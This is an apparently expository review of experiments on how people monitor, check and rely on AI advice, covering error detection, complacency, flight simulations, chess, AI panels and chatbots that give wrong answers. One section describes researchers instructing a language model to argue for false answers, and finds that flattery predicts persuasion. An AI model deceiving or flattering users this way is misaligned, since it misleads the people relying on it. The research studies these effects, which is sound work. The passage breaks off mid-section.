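If errors are independent, a system that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of giving 100 correct answers in a row (0.99^100), and a system that is wrong 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance. An operator who has seen 100 correct answers in a row therefore has good evidence that the system is not very poor, but can hardly tell which of these two it is. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, they would need to see 299 correct answers in a row.

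That calculation assumes the operator checks every answer and notices every error. The next table gives the chance of finding no errors in 100 cases under less favourable conditions.

| System's true error rate | Every case checked, all errors noticed | Every case checked, 80% of errors noticed | One case in five checked, 80% of errors noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 92% | 98% |
| 1% | 37% | 45% | 85% |
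| 5% | 0.6% | 2% | 45% |

If a system makes five errors in every hundred cases, an operator who checks a fifth of the cases will find no errors almost half the time. This is particularly dangerous when a good system gets worse, perhaps because of a software update or a change in the cases it receives. Tan and colleagues call this silent reliability degradation. The system gives no sign of the change, so operators must infer it from scattered errors while they work.

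Reduced checking can also more than cancel out an improvement in the system. Suppose a system gets 1% of 10,000 cases wrong, and the operator checks every case and catches 80% of the errors, leaving 20 uncorrected. A new version then halves the error rate, and the operator, reassured, checks only a random fifth of the cases. About 10 of the 50 errors fall in that fifth. The operator catches 8 of them, so 42 remain uncorrected, more than twice as many as before.

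With the better system, the operator could have reduced checking to three-quarters of the cases without letting through more than the original 20 errors. Checking only a fifth would have been justified if the system's error rate had fallen to about 0.24%, less than a quarter of what it was.

The operator may not notice any of this, because the number of errors found has dropped from 80 to 8. If they divide the errors by the 10,000 cases processed, the system appears to have become ten times as accurate. Dividing by the 2,000 cases they checked gives an error rate of 0.4%, close to the true 0.5%. An operator who counts checks as well as errors can therefore avoid the false impression that drives the loop.

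### Experiments on monitoring and checking

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested whether monitoring gets worse with use. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants, either high or low, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants using the constant-reliability routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those using the variable one.

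The result supports only part of the loop. Constant reliability made detection worse in general, which suggests that predictability mattered as well as perceived accuracy. If people had monitored less only because they believed the automation was accurate, those with constantly poor automation should have stayed alert. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. This finding fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which complacency appears when other work competes for attention. It doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, since each session lasted only that long.

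Evidence that trust itself reduces monitoring is weaker than its prominence in textbooks suggests. Muir and Moray (1996) had people run a simulated milk-pasteurising plant and reported that operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, which failed and found data patterns inconsistent with the original.

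An experiment with recruiters better supports the link between a system's quality and people's effort. As Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI systems of different quality to help them assess applicants' mathematical skills, which were not obvious from the résumés. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. They performed worse than recruiters with the lower-quality AI, who stayed alert and got better at using it. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people having no reason to work hard when the AI is very good.

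However, good advice does not always make people rely on it more. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) compared an AI that always gave advice with one that stayed silent on some decisions. Acceptance declined over time even though the advice was always appropriate. The paper attributes the decline to the accumulating effort of evaluating advice. An operator who tires of checking advice can start accepting all of it, as the loop predicts, but can also start ignoring it. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites Lu and Yin's finding that people who got little feedback on an AI's performance fell back on rules of thumb that could lead to over-reliance or under-reliance.

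The older experiments may also apply less well to chatbots. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) notes that the studies it reviews do not directly test whether trust reduces checking in everyday chatbot conversations. Operators in many earlier studies had no independent way to check a recommendation before acting on it, whereas a chatbot user can look up a fact, generate the answer again or ask the system to explain itself. Of these, only looking up the fact gives evidence from outside the system. A second answer from the same chatbot may well repeat the first one's mistake, and counting it as independent confirmation is an error known as correlation neglect.

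*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed ordinary users in three waves. The share using AI daily rose from 76.2% to 95.7%, while confidence in verifying answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. These figures are self-reported, and the drop in confidence doesn't show that people checked less. It might reflect a more realistic view of how hard checking is. Tracking how often the same people actually check answers over months would give stronger evidence. Studies of how often programmers let coding agents act without approval have begun to do this.

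### When following advice hides its errors

An operator can also miss a system's errors because following its advice determines which outcomes they see. A doctor who always gives a recommended drug never finds out how those patients would have done without it. If most of them recover, the recommendation looks good, even if they would have recovered anyway.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied this with physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the chance of recovery was the same in both groups.

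The drug worked in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians in the final sample, and did nothing in the second, which had 118. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
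| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating, both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the AI's labels look right. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients would recover overall, compared with about 48% of the others, because physicians gave more of them an effective drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients separately, who recovered equally often in both groups.

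In the second experiment, the average physician gave the useless drug to 23 or 24 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients and saw about 16 of them recover. Within that group, the physician could learn that the drug made no difference only by comparing these patients with the six or seven left untreated. A physician who treated all 30 would have had no untreated patients in the group for comparison.

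However, missing evidence can explain only part of the result. Across both groups, the average physician in the second experiment left about 25 patients untreated and saw roughly 18 of them recover. That is enough to raise serious doubts about a drug with the same recovery rate, yet their ratings of its effectiveness were far above zero. Vinas and colleagues suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias contributed, along with a tendency to see cause and effect whenever a treatment and a recovery are both common. Physicians who gave the drug to more "low sensitivity" patients also rated it as more effective for them. Their choices may have shaped their beliefs, or physicians who believed in the drug may have prescribed it more.

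The experiments never used labels from a human expert, so they can't show whether physicians deferred to the AI in particular or would have followed any official-looking label. In the first experiment, physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels measurably more closely. This fits poorly with the idea that perceived accuracy drives deference, but the experiment measured perceived accuracy crudely, with one question after the task.

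The physicians may also have had good reasons to follow the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories and were not warned that the AI was untested, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established protocols. Vinas and colleagues accept that this deference could be reasonable, but argue that the effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. Their argument is strongest for the second experiment, where physicians had little reason to rate a useless drug at 67.6 after 60 patients, even if giving an unfamiliar drug on an AI's recommendation may have been sensible.

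### Decisions after the advice stops

While a system is available and accurate, an operator who has stopped thinking about the decisions may perform as well as one who hasn't, but their performance differs once the advice stops.

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration*, tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles. The participants played some games without help, some in which an AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments, and some in which it only told them the moment was critical.

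Players shown the best move played better at that moment, but in the moves that followed they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who received only the alert improved less at the critical moment but played better afterwards. Poulidis and colleagues think that a ready-made answer interrupts players' thinking and reduces their effort, leaving them less prepared for what comes next. A strong computer move may also lead to a position that the player would never have chosen and doesn't understand, in which case they would struggle even if they were trying as hard as before.

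Players still did better with either kind of help than with none, so the later mistakes reduced the benefit of the advice but didn't cancel it. Expert players got more than 70% as much benefit from the alerts as from being shown the move, while weaker players gained less from the alerts. The effect also appeared within single games, so it can't be the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

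*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) looked at how people used an AI assistant for the board game Othello before playing without it. One participant opened by asking where to play, then sent "now?" four times and acted on the answers. The participant did well with the assistant, but the exchange didn't require them to understand the board. The paper concludes that pure delegation may produce high scores with the assistant and hurt performance without it. The example illustrates the risk, but a single player who does badly alone may have been bad at Othello to begin with.

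### When checking less makes sense

An operator who checks a nearly perfect system as thoroughly as a poor one wastes some time. On average, a check prevents harm equal to the error rate times the share of errors that a check catches times the harm each error does. If preventing that much harm doesn't justify the time the check takes, the operator should skip it.

Suppose that each check costs £3 of staff time and catches 80% of errors, and that each uncorrected error costs £500. At an error rate of 1%, a check prevents £4 of harm on average, so it is worth making. At 0.5% it prevents only £2, less than it costs. So in the earlier example, the operator was right to check fewer cases after the error rate halved, even though uncorrected errors rose from 20 to 42. Checking all 10,000 cases would have cost £30,000 and prevented £20,000 of harm. But if each error cost £5,000, a check would prevent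 £20 of harm, and the operator should have kept checking every case.

This defence holds only if the operator uses the system's real error rate. Someone who found 8 errors and divided by all 10,000 cases, including those never checked, would estimate the rate at 0.08% instead of 0.5%, and so value each check at about a sixth of what it was worth. To keep the estimate accurate, the operator has to go on checking a random sample even when individual checks are no longer worth the effort. If checks catch 80% of errors, finding none in about 370 checks would give 95% confidence that the true rate was below 1%. The sample also has to be recent, because the system may have changed since an older one was taken.

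An operator can also save time by checking the cases most likely to be wrong. If the fifth of cases they check contains 40 of the 50 errors, they will catch 32 and leave 18, which is slightly better than checking everything under the old system. They still need the random sample to find out whether errors have started to appear among the cases they thought were safe.

The participants in the flight simulations are harder to defend on these grounds. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates that the best way to divide attention in such a task is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to published data, the paper's model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation had used a monitoring strategy with greater losses. High reliability alone therefore does not justify monitoring less, and whether doing so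 is a mistake depends on the potential losses in the particular task.

The person who saves effort by not checking an AI system's output may not be the one harmed by its errors. A clerk who stops checking the system's decisions on benefit claims gets through the day's work faster, while a claimant whom the system wrongly rejects loses the money. Checking less may therefore be rational for the clerk. An employer who wants the claims checked would have to give the clerk time to do it and treat catching errors as part of the job.

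## Experiments on which source people follow

An operator who no longer checks each answer must still decide which source to believe when two disagree. People can rarely measure a source's accuracy, so they infer it from signs such as its past record, a published accuracy figure, a confidence score next to the answer, or how often it agrees with them. Experimenters vary these signs and observe which source's answer people adopt.

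Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people tended to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. These best-known early findings appear to conflict, but they can both be true if people expect algorithms to be accurate and react strongly when they see one fail. Yin and colleagues (2019) found that how far people relied on a model depended on both the accuracy researchers stated for it and the accuracy people observed, and that the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure.

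Many operators have neither a stated figure nor any feedback. Lu and Yin (2021) found that people in this position judged a model by how often it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. How well this works depends on how good the person is. If a person answers a share p of yes-or-no questions correctly, a system answers a share a correctly, and their errors are independent, then

agreement rate = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)a

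As in the earlier example, someone who is right 80% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate system on 74% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on only 56%, a gap they could notice within a few dozen questions. Someone who is right 55% of the time will agree with the two systems on 54% and 51% of questions, and would need about two thousand questions to tell them apart. Someone who is right less than 50% of the time will agree more often with the less accurate system.

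Restricting the comparison to confident answers helps only if those answers are usually right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people questions chosen to be difficult, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On questions like these, a system's agreement with a person's confident answers is almost no evidence that the system is accurate.

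### Assistants with good and bad records

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's record. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is rougher than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

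In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It took the participant's side in two of the four. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's first answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first two experiments, which used GPT-4.5, the fifth question was one the participant felt very unsure about. Participants in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, while those in Experiment 2 never did. Experiment 3 assigned feedback at random and left out the half-right assistant. Its fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly and with the most confidence, so the assistant's last answer was always wrong. Experiment 4 gave everyone feedback and compared GPT-5 with human advisers.

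| Experiment | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: adviser right half the time | Switched: adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 23% | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 95% | yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 95% | no | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 90% | yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
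| 4, human adviser | 90% | yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

When participants got feedback, they followed the assistant with the better record more often. Without feedback, the record made no measurable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3 could be chance. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate at which people would have changed their minds anyway at about 40% in Experiment 1 and 3% in Experiment 3. Even so, when participants in Experiment 1 knew that an assistant had been wrong four times in a row, they followed it more often than chance would explain.

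Part of Experiment 3 replaced the conversation with a single line stating the assistant's answer. Participants followed these hints in 17% of cases, compared with 42% for conversations. But those who got feedback still followed a source with a perfect record more often (25%) than one that had always been wrong (6%). A source's record can therefore affect reliance without any argument or rapport.

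At the end of Experiment 3, the 67% of participants who trusted the previously accurate assistant all gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Yet switching was sensible given what they knew. Across these experiments, people's confident answers were right 55% of the time. Under a standard rule for short records, a source with four right answers out of four has a 5-in-6 chance of being right again. If these rates hold and the person's and source's errors are independent, the source will be right in about 80% of their disagreements, compared with about 14% for a source with four wrong answers out of four. A person who defers for good reasons will still follow some wrong advice, and will follow more of it if somebody deliberately builds up a good record first.

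Participants who got no feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had rejected false claims followed the same assistant just as readily in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. Resistance also depended on confidence. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood if the participant was 90% confident, but only 1 point more if the participant was 50% confident.

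Participants' ratings of the assistants were often more discerning than their behavior. In Experiment 1, they rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong assistant's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had followed it. They also couldn't tell why the assistant was wrong, rating honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. The difference between mistakes and deception matters to an operator because the errors of a system with conflicting aims are unlikely to be random.

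### Where trust starts, and what raises it

Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the beginning, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start cautiously and trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 4, 83% of the people who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation, when it had no track record, gave way to it. In Experiment 1, the share of disagreements in which participants gave way rose from 80% to 95% between the first and fourth conversations for the always-right assistant, but fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right one and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one.

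Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these assistants starts high and "is lost rather than gained". There is good support for the claim that trust starts high, but the claim that it is lost rather than gained is too strong. In Experiment 3, participants who could see that the assistant had been right followed it more often (67%) than those who couldn't (38%). One possible reason is that participants also learned about their own accuracy from the feedback, since two of the four confident answers they discussed turned out to be wrong. In Experiment 4, a perfect record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90% when the researchers compared conversations in which it was equally likely to be arguing for the truth. That increase was no longer statistically clear when they used a different starting point.

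In Experiment 4, participants also favoured the AI over human advisers, ending up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time across all conversations. A perfect record made participants more likely to follow the AI but had no measurable effect on how often they followed the humans. However, the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and they argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them, which contradicted their own first answer in 48% of cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an AI would compare with a doctor or an engineer.

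The result also does not show that people prefer advice because it comes from an AI. The researchers described both kinds of adviser only as "an advisor", although 94% of the people who talked to the AI guessed that it was one. The AI also argued differently from the humans. Its messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations and the AI in about 5%. A confused explanation may have cancelled the benefit of an adviser's earlier correct answers.

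Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. When the AI's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had begun the conversation. If 60% of people would otherwise have agreed, that increase would raise the share to about 79%. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed willing to agree. GPT-5 also flattered participants in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and people still followed GPT-5 most of the time, so flattery may help but can't explain most of the reliance.

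Participants who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were more accurate at first, but they were not clearly harder to persuade. Those who said they enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

If people expect too much of an AI system, telling them its real accuracy ought to help. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each one and could switch to it. They won $3 if their final guess on a randomly chosen transcript was right.

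The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60% accuracy). Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers told about half the participants how accurate the AI was and left the others to form their own expectations.

Participants who didn't know that the AI was 20% accurate did significantly worse with its help than alone. Telling them its accuracy prevented the loss. The 60% accurate AI improved their final answers whether or not they knew its accuracy. The 40% accurate AI didn't improve their final answers even when they knew its accuracy, and when they didn't know, their final accuracy fell slightly but not significantly.

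Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a model in which people follow the AI if they expect it to be more accurate than they are. People who know the AI's real accuracy use that instead of their expectation. Knowing it changes their choice only when their own accuracy lies between the accuracy they would have expected of the AI and its real accuracy.

Suppose a person is right 40% of the time and expects the AI to be right 55% of the time. Without information about its accuracy, they will adopt all its answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time, they gain 20 percentage points, and learning its accuracy changes nothing. If it is right 20% of the time, they lose 20 points, a loss they would avoid if they learned its accuracy and kept their own answers. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how many of the AI's guesses they thought were right, and the answers broadly fitted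 this account. Participants relied too much on the weaker AIs because they overestimated how accurate those AIs were.

Comparing people who knew the AI's accuracy with people who didn't is fair, because both groups read the same transcripts. Comparisons between the three AIs are less reliable, because each AI was paired with a different set of five transcripts. Participants' own guesses were worse than chance on the transcripts paired with the 20% accurate AI and better than chance on the others, so the transcripts this AI got wrong may also have misled people.

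Participants also learned how many of the AI's answers were right on the cases in front of them, which is better information than most operators can get. A hospital or bank usually has an average from a test on other cases, which may be easier or harder than its own. To decide whether to follow the AI, operators must also know their own accuracy, so those who overrate themselves could choose wrongly even with a correct figure for the AI.

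Choosing to consult a system is different from following its advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, who offered participants a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67% of the time, without telling them its accuracy. Only a minority chose to use it, but those who did almost always followed its predictions. Studying only people who chose a tool can therefore overstate how much others would rely on it. If a study requires everyone to look at the tool's advice, its results may not show how many people would have ignored it given the choice.

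### Panels of several AIs

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested what happens when people put the same question to several AI systems and compare the answers. In the main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. After giving a first answer, they saw predictions and short explanations from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases (70%), while participants alone were right about 64% of the time.

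In two of the tasks, people gave better final answers with three AIs than with one. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task. The number of AIs made no clear difference in the reoffending task. Five AIs were no better than three in any task.

All the AIs for a task learned from the same 500 training cases, so their errors weren't independent. If they had been, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. A simple majority vote would have improved accuracy by less than these figures imply. The way participants responded to disagreement may also have limited the benefit. The table shows how often they switched answers when the AI or the panel's majority disagreed with their first one. The last row gives the chance that the AI or majority is right if the AIs' errors are independent.

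| | One AI | Three agree | Two against one | Five agree | Four against one | Three against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Chance of being right, if independent | 70% | 93% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 70% |

If the AIs err independently, each dissenting vote cancels one from the majority. A three-to-two vote should then count as much as one AI's answer, and a four-to-one vote as much as three AIs in agreement. Participants gave divided panels less weight than that. In all three tasks, they followed a three-to-two majority less often than they followed a single AI. This may be partly because panels were divided on harder cases, where the majority was less likely to be right. Tsuchiya and Baba also think near-even splits confused people, and they report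 that final accuracy did not improve after such splits.

Unanimous panels had the opposite problem, because participants often gave up correct answers to follow them. When all three AIs were wrong about someone's income and the participant had been right, the participant kept the right answer only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when the panel was divided. The figures were 42% and 75% for reoffending, and 32% and 65% for dating. People who follow a unanimous panel this readily risk correlation neglect, which here means treating the AIs' answers as independent evidence even though the AIs had learned from the same data. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that someone could run many copies of an AI to create an artificial majority.

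Tsuchiya and Baba attribute some of this majority-following to conformity, in which people go along with a group either because they think it knows better or because they feel pressure to fit in. The evidence for pressure is weak. Participants' average ratings of the pressure they felt from the AIs were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher with five AIs than with one. People who felt more pressure switched more often in only one of the nine groups. In another comparison, giving the AIs names, photographs of faces and a conversational style made no measurable difference to accuracy or reliance. Most participants were probably treating agreement as a sign of accuracy.

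### Choosing an adviser whose reasons one shares

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether people choose an adviser mainly because it recommends what they already favour, using personal dilemmas such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. It used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 participants, and worked out which option those values favoured in each dilemma. Participants then read advice from three AI advisers. One recommended the favoured option for reasons that matched the participant's values, one recommended it for other reasons, and one appealed to the participant's values but recommended the other option.

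For example, a participant who cared more about other people than about achievement might hear one adviser recommend attending the party because it shows care for the friend. Another would recommend attending because it helps the participant's reputation. The third would recommend staying home, because caring for a friend over the years also means not exhausting oneself.

When participants chose which adviser they wanted to ask, they picked the one that shared their reasons but not their decision in 40% of cases, the one that shared both in 31%, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. They may have wanted to hear a case for the other option from someone who cared about the same things. But the researchers inferred participants' decisions from the questionnaire and never asked them what they would do, so some may have preferred the option that the adviser recommended.

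When participants considered using the same three advisers for new tasks, such as answering a hostile comment or screening job applicants, they no longer consistently preferred any of them. They rejected every adviser more often as the control on offer increased, from 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act alone. Whether people will listen to an adviser is thus a poor guide to whether they will give it effective authority. These dilemmas have no ground truth, so the results can't show whether people would also choose a dissenting adviser when they wanted a correct diagnosis or sales forecast.

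### An AI that corrects a human expert

Some people depend on an AI indirectly, through an expert adviser who uses it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues studied this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), with 157 participants who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. The adviser made no mistake in half of the versions, and in the rest failed to notice that the student had picked a course they couldn't take.

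The participants saw the mistake corrected in one of three ways. The adviser caught it by consulting a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check the plan, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule but had no way to check it independently.

Mistakes lowered trust in the adviser on every measure, including perceived expertise, honesty and goodwill, and made participants less willing to use the adviser again. But participants who saw the AI catch a mistake trusted the AI no more than those who saw it work with an adviser who made none. Whether the adviser had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in automatically also made no clear difference. On average, participants lost the least trust in the adviser with automatic monitoring and the most without any AI, but those differences could be due to chance.

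Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that participants still held the human adviser responsible, blaming the adviser for the mistake without crediting the AI for the correction. But the experiment measured trust, not responsibility, so other explanations are possible. Participants may have assumed from the start that a checking tool would work, so they learned nothing new from seeing it work. This would fit the high initial reliance that Jones and colleagues found. The AI was also right every time it intervened, so the experiment can't show whether a false alarm would have reduced trust in the AI as much as a missed error reduced trust in the adviser.

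The finding suggests that when organisations make AI checks visible, clients who see only the expert's errors and the AI's corrections may trust the expert less, even when the two together are more accurate than the expert alone. An expert who expects this has a reason to hide the corrections, or to accept every correction quickly to move the conversation on. The experiment did not test how experts respond.

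### Short sessions, low stakes and chosen error rates

These experiments all lasted about an hour or less. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each conversation, and the researchers measured their opinions immediately afterwards. Kim and colleagues showed each participant a single advising session. Neither study could test whether people become more careful after months of occasional errors, or stop paying attention after months without any.

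Participants also faced few consequences for mistakes. Jones and colleagues paid nothing extra for right answers, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used imaginary tasks. Higher stakes might make people check more, or make them more willing to follow a recommendation to avoid blame. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants disagreed with a single AI, they followed it less often on reoffending (33%) than on income (54%). They had been reminded that reoffending predictions matter in real courts, but the two tasks differ in other ways too, so the stakes may not be the cause.

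The experimenters also chose when the AI would be wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the model that argued for false answers could have given the right ones, but the experimenters had instructed it to defend the false ones, and it did so fluently. A model that makes an unintended mistake might contradict itself or express doubt, unless its developers have discouraged it from answering "I don't know". Participants who got feedback also learned the right answer immediately from a source they had no reason to question, whereas a manager who follows an AI's forecast may wait a year for the outcome and then be unable to tell what caused it.

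Error rates in these experiments are also much higher than in many systems that people come to trust. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a participant has about a 5% chance of seeing an error in five answers and about a 40% chance in 50. Experimenters therefore have to use less accurate systems, or plant errors, to observe how people respond to mistakes. But participants who see an error in every second or third answer get frequent reminders that the system is fallible, which operators of a highly accurate system seldom get.

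## Experiments in which the public receives wrong AI advice

In two sets of experiments from 2026, members of the public could consult a chatbot designed to be wrong at least half the time. When people used it, they adopted most of its wrong answers, and access to it made them more confident in the answers they submitted.

### Film questions that an AI gets wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant received six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always say "I don't know" or leave the space blank. Some could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, about each question, while the rest had no AI. The researchers chose details that people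 rarely write about online, so that a model trained mostly on online text would tend to invent an answer.

The model answered live in Experiment 1a and failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Experiment 1b replicated the test with recorded answers, which the later experiments also used. Experiments 2 to 4 paid half the participants for accuracy. These participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. Experiment 3 reminded them of this rule at every question. Experiment 4 did the same, but showed the AI's answer automatically instead of waiting for people to ask.

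| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
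| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in Experiments 2 to 4, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Wrong answers rose from about 45% to 89%. Roughly 26 points of that increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 18 points came from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. An unpaid participant loses nothing by replacing "I don't know" with the AI's guess, but replacing a right answer lowers their score.

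The scores suggest that most unpaid participants copied the AI. Of the 18 recorded answers, one and arguably two were correct under the researchers' marking scheme (that a turtle was green, and that a uniform was white). A person who copied every recorded answer would therefore have scored between 6% and 11% on average, and the unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11%.

Participants rated their confidence in each answer, from 0 to 100, only in Experiment 2. Without AI or payment, their average confidence was 29.6 and they got 27.6% of the questions right. With AI, their average confidence was 75.9 and they got 10.0% right. The close match in the group without AI may be partly luck, because it's unclear what a confidence rating means for someone who declined to answer. But the 66-point gap in the group with AI is too large for that uncertainty to matter much.

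Press summaries such as The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* combine the fall in refusals from 44% to 3% with this rise in confidence, but the two results come from different experiments. In Experiment 2, where the researchers measured confidence, refusals without AI were only 17%. Marcoccia and colleagues think asking for a confidence rating may have encouraged people to guess.

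Displaying the advice automatically made little difference. In Experiment 3, unpaid participants had asked for advice on 5.3 of the six questions anyway. But the result from Experiment 4 rules out the explanation that the effect depends on people choosing to consult an AI they already trust.

Payment helped slightly. The researchers had predicted that it would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. In Experiment 2, payment had no clear effect on refusals. In Experiment 3, it raised refusals by about 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, but the gap between these two increases could be due to chance. Paid participants also asked for advice less often, on an average of 4.5 questions instead of 5.3 in Experiment 3.

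Even so, the paid participants with AI would lose 36 to 39 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, at the average rates in the table, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those without AI. Participants could have avoided any loss by leaving every answer blank.

### Optional help with reasoning puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

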